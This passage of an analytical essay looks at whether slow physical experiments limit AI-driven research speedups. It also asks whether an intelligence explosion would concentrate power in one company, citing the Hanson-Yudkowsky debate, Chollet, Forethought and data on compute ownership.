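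The original A-Lab paper reported 41 new materials from 58 targets. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined these and two more that the A-Lab team had made with human help, and concluded that none was new. They argued that the automatic X-ray analysis was unreliable. They also thought two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials in which different elements share positions at random, whereas the predictions had given each element its own position.

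In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied that "new" had meant new to the platform, not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the X-ray data by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive. Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions, because they count a partly disordered version of a target as a success. The work still demonstrates automated synthesis, but it is no longer good evidence that robots discovered dozens of materials in 17 days. The correction took about two years to appear. Journals are slow, and better software could check X-ray data sooner, but if a laboratory produces results faster than anyone can verify them, the delay moves to verification.

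In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, Sisson (2026) reports that the A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. The speedup must come mostly from running more experiments, since automation doesn't make powders react 100 times faster. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) recommends that anyone who reports throughput also state how long a batch takes, how many devices run in parallel and what resources failed attempts use. People still choose the A-Lab's direction and refine its machines. When a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert, checks the cameras and tries to fix it remotely.

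OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested far more recipes. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 look for mixtures that would make a fluorescent protein more cheaply through cell-free protein synthesis. This method uses the machinery from broken-open bacteria, so nobody has to grow living cells for each test. GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells, each plate testing 78 mixtures four times. Ginkgo's robots filled the plates, incubated them and measured how brightly each well glowed, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round.

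Over six months the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures, or 200 a day. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 that another group had recently reported, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

Only six rounds were completed in those six months. The mixtures usually needed 20 hours in the incubator, so if all the plates in each round had run side by side, incubation would have taken five days in total. The other 97% of the time was not biologically necessary. Ginkgo's staff had to prepare reagents, buy new ones for GPT-5's designs and fix ingredients that the machines dispensed unevenly, and the plates had to share equipment with other work. The last three rounds took two months, twice the pace of the first three. With better organisation, a round every few days looks possible, which would cut the time per round about tenfold without speeding up any reaction.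 Among these systems, this is the best evidence that today's time per round is not fixed.

People did more of the work than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols, loaded the materials and retested the best mixtures by hand in small tubes. The $422 figure comes from those manual retests. After the third round, they also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and the paper that described the previous record. Results then improved sharply, but nobody can say how much of the gain GPT-5 would have found without these changes. GPT-5 did suggest several of that paper's important ingredients before seeing it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work covered one protein in one system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other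 proteins, a standard test detected only six.

Flow reactors, in which ingredients react as they move along a narrow channel, can speed up data collection further. Older self-driving laboratories set the conditions, waited up to an hour for the reaction to finish and then measured the product. NC State's *Researchers Hit ‘Fast Forward’ on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025) describes a system that changes the conditions continuously and takes a reading every half second. Software then matches each reading to the equivalent steady conditions. The researchers tested the system on quantum dots, tiny crystals whose colour depends on their size, and collected at least ten times as much data as the older method in the same time. After training on this data, the software found the best candidates on its first try.

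The same group's abstract for a Materials Research Society meeting, MRS (2025), reports that throughput rose more than a hundredfold while the time needed fell by half. Readings taken half a second apart contain some of the same information, so a hundred times as much data provides less than a hundred times as much information. The method only suits reactions that run in a liquid and that a sensor can follow as they happen.

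Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* presents a newer system in which AI agents design molecules, test them with a liquid-handling robot and revise their designs. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report on the system, describes software that keeps a digital copy of the workbench and checks each plan for collisions, empty pipettes and mismatched containers before the robot moves. In one test with the protein myoglobin, the agents identified what seemed to be a better molecule, but controls showed that it did not really recognise its target. The agents then changed their design rules and got better results in the next round. Scientists still review the sequences and plans and supervise the robot. Google calls the system a research prototype and sees its main value in shortening the work between a prediction and its test.

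Companies are now trying to do this at a larger scale. According to Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, the start-up of that name wants to find a high-temperature superconductor and has built its first laboratory around powder synthesis, so it will face furnace times much like the A-Lab's. Designing and building new laboratories also remains slow, according to Alsaiari (2025) in *Intelligent Flow Chemistry*. At the A-Lab, the team once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could press its start button.

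### Waiting for chips, cells and patients

A wafer of advanced chips typically spends about three months in the factory, and packaging and testing add weeks. If results arrive every four months, designers get three rounds a year. But wafers spend much of their factory time waiting between machines, and a factory can move a few urgent batches of test chips to the front of the queue. To test a single new layer, engineers can also run only the steps that matter for it, which may take days or weeks. Moving batches forward can't speed up mass production, because not every wafer can go first. A takeoff that lasts a year or less would also have to rely on existing factories.

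Chip makers also have to know how long a product will last. They cannot wait ten years, so they heat chips to make them age faster. For many kinds of failure, the speed-up is

exp[(*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)]

*T*₁ is the normal temperature and *T*₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin. *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *E* is the energy barrier that the ageing process must overcome. For a chip that normally runs at 55 °C, a test at 125 °C and a barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, the speed-up is about 78. A test of 1,000 hours, or six weeks, is then equivalent to nearly nine years of use. If the barrier is really 0.5 electronvolts, the same test is equivalent to only two and a half years. For a new material, researchers have to measure the barrier first, and too much heat can cause failures that would never happen in normal use. AI might find better early signs of wear, but researchers would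 need long tests to confirm that the signs are reliable.

Experiments that use living cells also have to wait for the cells to grow. Under good conditions, *E. coli* bacteria double about every 20 minutes, so one cell becomes a million in about seven hours. Many human cell lines need about a day per doubling, so the same growth takes about twenty days. Sometimes researchers can keep this wait from delaying the next round of experiments. Smith and colleagues still grew bacteria overnight and then in a fermenter, but they could freeze the extract and use it later. A study of whether a drug extends the lives of mice can't avoid the wait in this way, because a mouse lives for two to three years.

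Clinical trials are slower still. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug acts on and to design the molecule. In early 2021, about 18 months after starting, it had a candidate. In a later trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) announced that the Phase 3 trial, the large study that regulators usually require before approval, had begun on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

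That would be 2029 or 2030, ten or eleven years after the project started. If AI had found the molecule in an afternoon, patients would get the drug only about a year and a half sooner.

AI could shorten parts of the remaining wait, for instance by finding suitable patients sooner or drafting the approval application overnight. But trials in this disease commonly follow each patient for about a year, because lung capacity declines slowly. If everything else took no time, the wait would fall from three to four years to one. Regulators could also accept earlier signs of benefit, though they would then know less about whether patients live longer or suffer rare side effects.

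### How much can simulation replace?

Simulation works best where people already understand the physics and can calculate it with little computing power. Chip designers check a circuit's logic and timing on computers before they send it to the factory. Every mistake they catch in simulation saves months, and better AI should catch more of them.

Calculating whether a laboratory can make a new material is harder. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI in materials research, reports that AI has predicted millions of structures to be stable, but that people had made only several hundred of them when the review was published. This is partly because nobody has tried to make most of them. But the predictions also have faults that more robots will not fix. At the A-Lab, errors in the calculations probably explain three of the 17 clear failures, and the calculations could not represent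 the disorder that Leeman and colleagues found so important.

AI models have the same difficulty with the stacked-chip insulators. All seven models that Discovered Materials tested could find new candidates by simulation, and the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged four per run. But only one candidate from all the models had a plausible way to make it. The test did not include the newest models of late 2026, which may do better. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes agents that run a complex simulation from start to finish. This lets many more researchers use the method but does not make the underlying physics more accurate.

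A laboratory can also build a simulator from its own measurements. The quantum-dot researchers used their data to make a digital model of the reaction, which then helped them produce dots of several chosen colours. As with AlphaFold, the initial experiments make many later ones unnecessary. This is probably the most promising way to cut the number of rounds, and high throughput helps because it produces the data quickly. But a model of one reaction is of little use for predicting a different one, and data on cells in a dish may not be enough to predict what a drug does to a liver over five years.

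No simulation of the human body is good enough to replace a clinical trial. Simulation can still help researchers find stronger drugs, which can be tested on fewer patients. Recruiting those patients takes less time, but researchers have to follow each one for just as long.

### When a fifth of the project cannot speed up

In a hypothetical ten-year project to develop a new material, design, analysis, paperwork and experiments that robots can speed up might take eight years, and tests that nobody can speed up might take two. If AI makes the first part *s* times faster, the project takes 8/*s* + 2 years. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which also applied to human code review at Anthropic.

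| Speed-up of the 80% | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 years | 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 2.8 years | 3.6 times |
| 100 times | about 2.1 years | 4.8 times |
| Unlimited | 2 years | 5 times |

Speeding up the first part 100 times instead of 10 saves less than nine months, and no amount of intelligence applied to that part can get the project below two years. Going faster requires changing the tests themselves. For example, running two one-year tests at the same time instead of one after the other would halve the fixed part and raise the limit on the overall speedup to ten times. This costs more because the second test is wasted whenever the first one fails, but better predictions of the first test's result reduce the expected waste.

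The limit also applies to each project separately. An organisation that could afford to start a thousand projects instead of ten would get a hundred times as many results, but the first would still arrive after two years. If the projects are independent, physical tests therefore delay results more than they reduce their number. If each project needs the result of the one before, the fivefold limit applies to the whole chain, and five projects that once took fifty years would take ten.

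AI research can include work that needs physical tests and work that doesn't. A new training method needs none, so this limit does not apply to it. A new generation of chips does need them, and if its materials, design and factory have to be developed one after another, several fixed waits add up before the chips can run any experiments.

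## Is self-improvement the work of many minds or of one organisation?

Slow experiments delay a company whether or not it has rivals, but step 4 is about the rivals. It claims that many organisations gather the information AI needs. In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for a sudden, large increase in an AI system's capability. Hanson expected improvement to come from many small innovations made and traded across a whole economy, while Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to build on each other inside one system.

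### The company that keeps its tools to itself

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool. It picks a set of tools that help improve one another and keeps almost all the improvements to itself. It goes public only when its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse most of them had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools never made the team radically more productive, even at making tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have saved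 it. He argues that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones build up slowly among the many people who make and use the tools.

Hanson also argued that it helps the best competitor finish far ahead of the others if quality depends on a few crucial choices, if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if rivals can learn little about each other's work. The gap shrinks when firms buy inputs from each other, because the winner's suppliers gain too. Hanson thinks farming and industry produced less lopsided results than earlier transitions because information leaked much more easily by then.

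Hanson still thought progress could be fast. He extrapolated from past jumps in growth to an economy that might double about once a month, which would make it 4,096 times as large after a year. This would be a fast takeoff with many actors. He complained that Yudkowsky had a theory of how fast growth would be but had not yet explained what it implied about how unequal the result would be.

### Reinvesting in the mind itself

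Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because a better computer mouse does not give its inventor a better brain. People used the brains that evolution had improved to invent writing and science, but they did not redesign evolution and could not use their inventions to rewrite the brain. An AI that understood its own design could improve the intelligence it uses to make further improvements.

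Yudkowsky compared this to interest on a bond. Someone who holds $10,000 in bonds at 5% for fifty years receives $25,000 if they spend the interest and gains about $105,000 if they reinvest it. In his view, a person who uses a new tool once is like the investor who spends the interest.

Some self-improvement loops soon stop. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, can speed itself up by compiling itself, but only once. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, made a few improvements and then ran out. Yudkowsky expected almost any self-improving AI either to stall like this or to explode, because steady progress in between would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. The evidence from 2026 doesn't fit either outcome well. AI took over a large part of the research work at Anthropic, and progress roughly doubled. But people still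 do some of that work, so this is not yet the closed loop he had in mind.

Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was relying on a new, untested theory, while Hanson's own argument used ideas about growth that economists had checked for decades. That is a fair point about method, but economists developed those ideas by studying economies in which no firm could manufacture its own researchers.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky set out what would have to be true for each side to be right. He first asks why the most advanced country doesn't pull further and further ahead if knowledge produces more knowledge. He answers that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, because China could easily import what others had already learned. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because their better genes never reached the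 chimpanzees.

One project would therefore pull ahead of the others if only a few projects led the field, they kept their research secret, and their systems differed so much that an improvement to one was useless to another. Its AI would also have to stay a single coordinated system as it grew. The whole field would advance together if many projects had similar systems and each earned more by selling a discovery than by keeping it secret. Large systems might also have to split into parts with their own goals.

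Yudkowsky leaned towards a single winner, mostly because he expected self-improvement to pay off so quickly that the other conditions would hardly matter. He reasoned that if one trick led to superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would find it in that time. He admitted that open-source chess programs had moved him towards Hanson's view, because sharing had made them improve faster.

These conditions mix the question of how many owners there are with the question of how many minds there are. Secrecy and the number of projects are about owners, while whether a large AI stays in one piece is about minds. An AI that splits into a thousand pieces on one company's computers still has one owner.

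### AlphaGo Zero

The argument resumed in October 2017, when DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero. The program taught itself the board game Go without studying any human games and reached superhuman strength in three days. It used one neural network and four of Google's specialised chips. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took this as evidence for his side. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he points out that the program did better without the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. On Hanson's view, such knowledge should have been hard to replace. A single laboratory had also pulled ahead without assembling parts from a market of specialised suppliers.

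Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, powerful tool, and that he had never claimed people had already found them all. Most software, he said, still solves problems through complicated combinations of such tools, and managing the complications is the hard part. He wanted to know whether one system could beat the rest of the world at a range of tasks as broad as the economy, and a Go program provided little evidence about that.

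Later progress supported Yudkowsky on the importance of simple designs. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of the post also applied to the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a standard design and a lot of computing power beat more specialised programs. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson could change his view of intelligence if he saw big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. The Transformer looks like one, since it accounted for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated.

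But Google published the Transformer, and every leading developer now uses some version of it. DeepMind published its method for AlphaGo Zero, and Facebook released a similar open-source program about seven months later. So progress can depend on a few big insights without leaving one organisation ahead. Language models also learned from text that millions of people wrote, so they fit Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge better than AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games.

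In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson restated his case in terms of three things, each of them rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three together would be one in a thousand. They are probably not independent, because an AI that got better at research in general would bring the first two together. Secrecy is separate, because a company can publish a breakthrough or hide it.

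### Does civilisation improve itself?

The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, took Hanson's position further in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argues that a brain by itself achieves very little, and that a clever person who grew up alone in the jungle would be "a hairless ape". In his view, most human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, tools, institutions and other people, so it is civilisation that improves itself, as it has for thousands of years. He says no individual person can build an AI more intelligent than themselves, and he expects that no individual AI will build one more intelligent than itself.

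Chollet adds that this loop has produced only linear progress. Physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, although far more people were working on it. He thinks this is because each field gets harder as it matures, so matching the early breakthroughs takes exponentially more effort. He doubts that anyone will again do for information theory what Claude Shannon did in a single paper in 1948. Researchers also need longer training, know less outside their specialities and find it harder to keep track of each other's work.

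Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He broadly agrees that science has not sped up much recently, but blames how people organise it. He rejects Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. If AI researchers thought a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same, he guesses that progress might be 50 times faster. Even with ρ at −0.4, the formula for labour and experiment compute gives a speedup of about five times, which also counts against Chollet's claim.

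The best reply to the claim about exponential effort builds on Yudkowsky's bond analogy. When physics got harder in the twentieth century, the additional physicists came from government and university funding, not from the discoveries themselves. In automated AI research, as in Eth and Davidson's example, discoveries more or less turn into additional researchers.

Suppose each equal step of progress takes three times as much effort as the last. If outsiders triple the staff after every step, the steps come at regular intervals, which is the linear progress Chollet describes. If each step itself more than triples research labour, the steps keep coming faster. An intelligence explosion is therefore possible even if the effort needed per step rises exponentially, as long as *r* is above 1.

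This reply concerns speed. Chollet could be wrong about that and still be right that AI draws on the work of a whole civilisation. But an AI company can download much of that work, and using it does not oblige the company to share what it builds.

### A society of agents

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, present a newer version of Chollet's idea, but unlike him they expect an explosion. They think the picture of a single mind improving itself until it far surpasses everyone else is almost certainly wrong. They say earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds. Language let each generation build on the last, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member understood, as when a Sumerian clerk kept grain accounts without knowing what the whole system did for the economy. They expect the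 next leap to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

Part of their evidence comes from an earlier study in which Evans, Agüera y Arcas and other researchers examined the reasoning that individual models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out before they answer. They found what they call a "society of thought", in which a model reasons from different points of view and uses each to question and correct the others. Nobody had trained the models to do this, but it increased when developers rewarded them only for correct answers. When the researchers amplified it, the models became more accurate on hard problems.

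The study is good evidence that argument helps reasoning but weak evidence about how widely AI will spread power, because the whole "society" runs inside one model that one company trained. The same is true of the agents that Evans and colleagues describe, which copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results. Evans and colleagues also note that a corporation can act as a single agent although it consists of many people.

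Evans and colleagues call for institutions in which AI systems with different values check one another, as courts and agencies do. They don't claim that many agents will automatically keep power in balance. They also say that fear of a single superintelligence leads to policies against something that may never exist. But a policy against one company gaining too much power would still make sense even if that company's AI turned out to be a society of a million agents.

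### Do larger groups invent more?

*Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), by the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, is the best-known evidence that it takes many minds to build complex technology. It compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had about 250 times as many people as Malekula and about five and a half times as many kinds of tool.

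Contact between islands seemed to help too. Chuuk, in frequent contact with its neighbours, had 40 kinds of tool for 9,200 people, while the more isolated Manus had 28 for 13,000. But the well-connected Trobriand Islands had only 19 for 8,000 people, and ten societies are too few to separate the effect of contact from other influences. Critics, including the philosopher Krist Vaesen and the anthropologist Mark Collard, argue that the pattern doesn't hold for hunter-gatherers, whose tools seem to depend more on their environment.

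Experiments avoid some of these problems. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2 to 16 people design arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, where they could copy one another. Larger groups were better at preserving the complicated net design and improving on it. Derex and Boyd (2016) later found that groups did better when their members could see only some of the others' work. When everyone could see everything, they copied the same early success and stopped exploring alternatives.

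A large human population is less likely to lose a skill when its best practitioners die or teach it badly, and it provides more variety. The first benefit matters little for software, because a company can copy an AI system perfectly as often as it likes.

Variety is harder to copy. Salvaggio points out that today's agents are mostly instances of one model with one training history, and argues that self-improvement needs more diverse input. Adding agents helps less when their errors are correlated. If a thousand agents each estimate some quantity and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is about as accurate as the average of two independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about as accurate as the average of ten independent estimates.

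Still, a company can reduce this correlation. It can train several different models, give them different data or keep some teams of agents from seeing other teams' work. Derex and Boyd's experiment suggests that separating teams in this way might help, and a company that controls all the connections between its agents can easily do it.

### What AI teams gain and lose

Teams of AI agents do well on work that divides into separate parts. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers, which could follow several lines of search at once, scored 90% higher than a single agent on the company's own test of research questions. Anthropic also found that such systems use about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. On a separate test of web browsing, it found that the amount of text used explained 80% of the differences in performance.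 Much of the gain may therefore come from using more compute rather than from collaboration.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025) controlled for this by comparing single agents with four kinds of team, in 180 configurations with similar budgets. On financial analysis, where agents can examine different documents separately, a team with a central coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Agents that worked without checking each other also missed many more errors than agents with a coordinator. These were 2025 models, and newer ones probably coordinate better, but a team can divide less of the work when a task's steps must happen in order.

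People have similar trouble. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played one game against more than 50,000 people, who discussed their moves online and voted, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. Kasparov won, but he was reading their discussions, which makes the result less impressive. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky says the crowd played far better than any of its members could have alone. He attributes its defeat partly to speech being a slow way to share thoughts. The crowd's best player could not copy a skill into thousands of other heads. AI agents that run the same model start with the same skills, and they can read each other's full notes within seconds.

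The results with agents give a company good reason to use teams of agents for part of its research, but no reason to share those teams with competitors. A coordinator that assigns the work and checks the answers is easier to set up inside one company than between rivals, who would have to show each other their unfinished research.

### Many minds, one owner

The number of minds involved does not determine the number of owners. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people to build the atomic bomb, which only one government had for the first four years. When a developer lets anyone download a model, thousands of organisations can own copies of what is in effect the same mind.

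The need for many minds implies many owners only if no single owner can run or obtain enough of those minds without giving its rivals about as much as it gets from them. Suppose one company does 20% of the world's AI research, while its rivals do the other 80% and share all their results with each other.

| What happens to the results | Research the company can use | Research each rival can use |
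|---|---|---|
| Nothing passes between the company and its rivals | 20 | 80 |
| The company gets the rivals' results and hides its own | 100 | 80 |
| Everyone gets everything | 100 | 100 |
| Nothing passes between them, but AI makes the company's own research effort ten times larger | 200 | 80 |

In the first row, which is UberTool's problem, a company that cuts itself off loses to a community that trades. In Engelbart's time, that was a good reason to bet against any single team. In the second row, progress comes from everyone, but the secretive company is still ahead. Depending on outsiders' discoveries therefore doesn't stop a company from staying ahead unless the outsiders can also withhold them, charge for them or learn something in return.

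The last row is the most serious difficulty for Hanson, because it drops the assumption that a company employs only a small share of the world's researchers. When AI does the research, a company can add minds by buying chips, which favours companies that can afford many chips. The row is an extreme case, since rivals would normally have good AI of their own. It also measures research effort rather than progress, so it doesn't account for duplicated work or limited experiments.

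The premise is most plausible where the missing information belongs to someone outside the AI companies. A hospital knows how its patients responded to a treatment, and a factory knows why its machines fail. They can sell this information to several AI companies, or to none. The premise is less plausible for research on training better models, because a large company can run most of the experiments itself. In Anthropic's supervision project, for example, the Claude agents worked for one company throughout, and Anthropic could decide whether to publish their findings.

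## Do costly experiments spread research out or concentrate it?

Whether a company can do its research alone depends partly on why experiments are scarce. If a test needs a machine that only one supplier makes, or patients in hospitals it doesn't run, the leading company has to buy, wait or cooperate like everyone else. If tests are merely expensive, the organisation with the most money and equipment can run the most of them.

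Suppose one company has $10 billion a year for experiments and another has $1 billion. If a test takes a year and costs $10 million, both can run it, and the richer company can't get the result any faster. The richer company can run a thousand of these tests a year while the other runs a hundred, but that helps only if it has a thousand worth running. If a test costs $2 billion, the richer company can run five a year, while the poorer one has to save for two years to run one. Slow experiments therefore tend to keep the two companies level, while expensive ones tend to separate them, though many experiments are both slow and expensive.

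### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides self-improvement into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and anything else that needs no new hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds the machines that print them). In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories.

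Forethought expects companies to automate software first, because it is entirely virtual and AI companies have plenty of data on their own work. Chip research is harder to automate, since much of the skill passes from one specialist to another and the tests are physical. Production would come last because it needs advanced robots. The earlier loops keep running when a later one starts, which gives three possible explosions:

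| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who controls it | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms, mostly in the US | Potentially very high |
| Software and chip technology | Many months to bring new technology into factories and make the chips | 75% | The same owners, with indirect influence for chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Lower |
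| Software, chip technology and chip production | Years to build new factories | 90% | All of these plus mining, construction and energy companies, with a larger role for China and the Gulf states | Lowest |

These probabilities are rough guesses about what happens after full automation, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation. Forethought thinks a large enough software explosion could concentrate power in one country or even one company.

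If a shortage of experiments stops the software loop from accelerating, a company needs better chips or more of them, and it cannot make those alone. This is a reason to expect slow progress to also be shared. In one of Forethought's scenarios, better software and chip technology are not enough to accelerate progress. It starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only later, as robots build more factories.

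But suppliers in five countries can all serve the same customer. ASML could slow the leader by refusing to sell machines to its chip maker, but it normally earns more by selling. A supplier with a veto also doesn't have leading AI of its own, so a takeoff could be unipolar even if a dozen companies had to agree to it. Governments can also use the veto to keep rivals out. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced type of machine to China.

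The order of the loops matters too. In another of Forethought's scenarios, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows down. To make further progress, the company that did this would need chip makers, but it would negotiate with them while it had far better AI than anyone else. It could offer them better designs, or earn enough from its AI to outbid every other customer.

### Colliders, chip factories and drug trials

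Other fields have had expensive experiments for decades. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva cost more than 4 billion Swiss francs to build. CERN, the organisation that runs it, has about 25 member states, which pay roughly in proportion to national income. ATLAS, one of the collider's main experiments, has about 3,000 scientific authors from about 40 countries.

The United States had tried to build a larger collider in Texas, mostly with its own money. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and the estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion to about $11 billion. The United States then contributed $531 million to the collider in Geneva. In this case, the cost forced even the richest country in the world to cooperate. But nobody could make money from the Higgs boson, so governments paid for the research and lost little by sharing what they found. CERN's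 founding treaty also requires it to publish its results.

Chipmaking, by contrast, became more concentrated as factories became more expensive. In the early 2000s, more than twenty companies could make the most advanced logic chips of the time. Today only TSMC, Samsung and Intel can. The cost of a leading factory has risen from two or three billion dollars to around $20 billion, and manufacturers have to invest again for every generation of chips. The company with the most orders can spread that cost over the most chips, and its profits help pay for the next factory. GlobalFoundries, one of the last companies to drop out, did so in 2018 because it could not justify the expense.

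Concentration in chip manufacturing has made it easier to compete in chip design. TSMC manufactures for any designer who can pay, so Nvidia, AMD and Apple don't need their own factories. The manufacturers depend on ASML, the only company that sells the machines for printing the finest patterns. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy a combined 23% of ASML and put €1.38 billion into its research, because none of them could get the next machines without ASML. The bottleneck made these rivals cooperate, but only these three companies could afford to take part.

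Drug trials are slow and expensive, yet hundreds of companies run them. Estimates of the average cost of a new drug, including failures, range from about $1 billion to $2.6 billion, and American regulators approve around 50 new drugs a year. No company has a tenth of worldwide sales, and small firms originate more than half of new drugs. Small firms can enter because they don't have to pay the whole cost at once. A first safety trial may cost a few million dollars, and if it goes well, a larger company will often pay for the rest. The hospitals that run the trials work for any sponsor, and public money pays for much of the basic biology.

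Patents also help spread research out. A patent gives a small firm something to sell before it has a product, and it usually covers a molecule rather than a whole approach to a disease, so other companies can develop similar drugs. Merck launched the first statin, a type of drug that lowers cholesterol, in 1987. Lipitor, the fifth on the American market, came from another company almost ten years later and became the best-selling drug in the world. Success in one disease also gives a company little advantage in the next, so companies that lead in one disease don't pull ahead in all of them.

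Developing a new drug costs more than the largest AI training runs have so far, so cost alone cannot explain why chipmaking has three leaders and medicine has hundreds of competitors. The number of competitors depends more on whether newcomers can enter in stages or rent what they need, and whether success in one round funds the next. By these standards, frontier AI research looks most like chipmaking. It is commercially valuable, each generation costs more than the last, and a better general model improves many products at once. Companies also protect their methods mainly through secrecy, so latecomers cannot learn them from patents. But AI developers can rent the equipment they need, just as chip designers can rent capacity in TSMC's factories.

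### Who has the computing power?

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Ownership is therefore concentrated and becoming more so, but the owners are not always the users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025, in units equivalent to one Nvidia H100 chip:

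| Developer | Compute used | Who owns most of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Cloud companies such as Microsoft |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Its parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Cloud companies, mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | Its parent company, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | Its parent company, SpaceX |

The figures are uncertain, and Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. But the developer with the most compute had only about three times as much as the one in fifth place. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), all five together probably used less than half of the world's supply. More compute also did not guarantee better models. DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but in May 2026 Epoch AI considered it behind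 both Anthropic and OpenAI at coding with AI agents.

AI companies also rent computing power to their rivals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for computing power from SpaceX's AI business, including an entire data centre, and Google both competes with Anthropic and supplies it. Renting keeps more companies competing than chip ownership alone would suggest, but the arrangement may not last through a takeoff. If AI research becomes valuable enough, a chip owner could earn more by running its own experiments than by renting its chips out.

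Large technology companies' capital spending is far beyond that in particle physics. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists what four companies expect to spend in 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Not all of it is for AI. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, roughly enough to build a Large Hadron Collider every two or three days. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will exceed $1 trillion in 2027.

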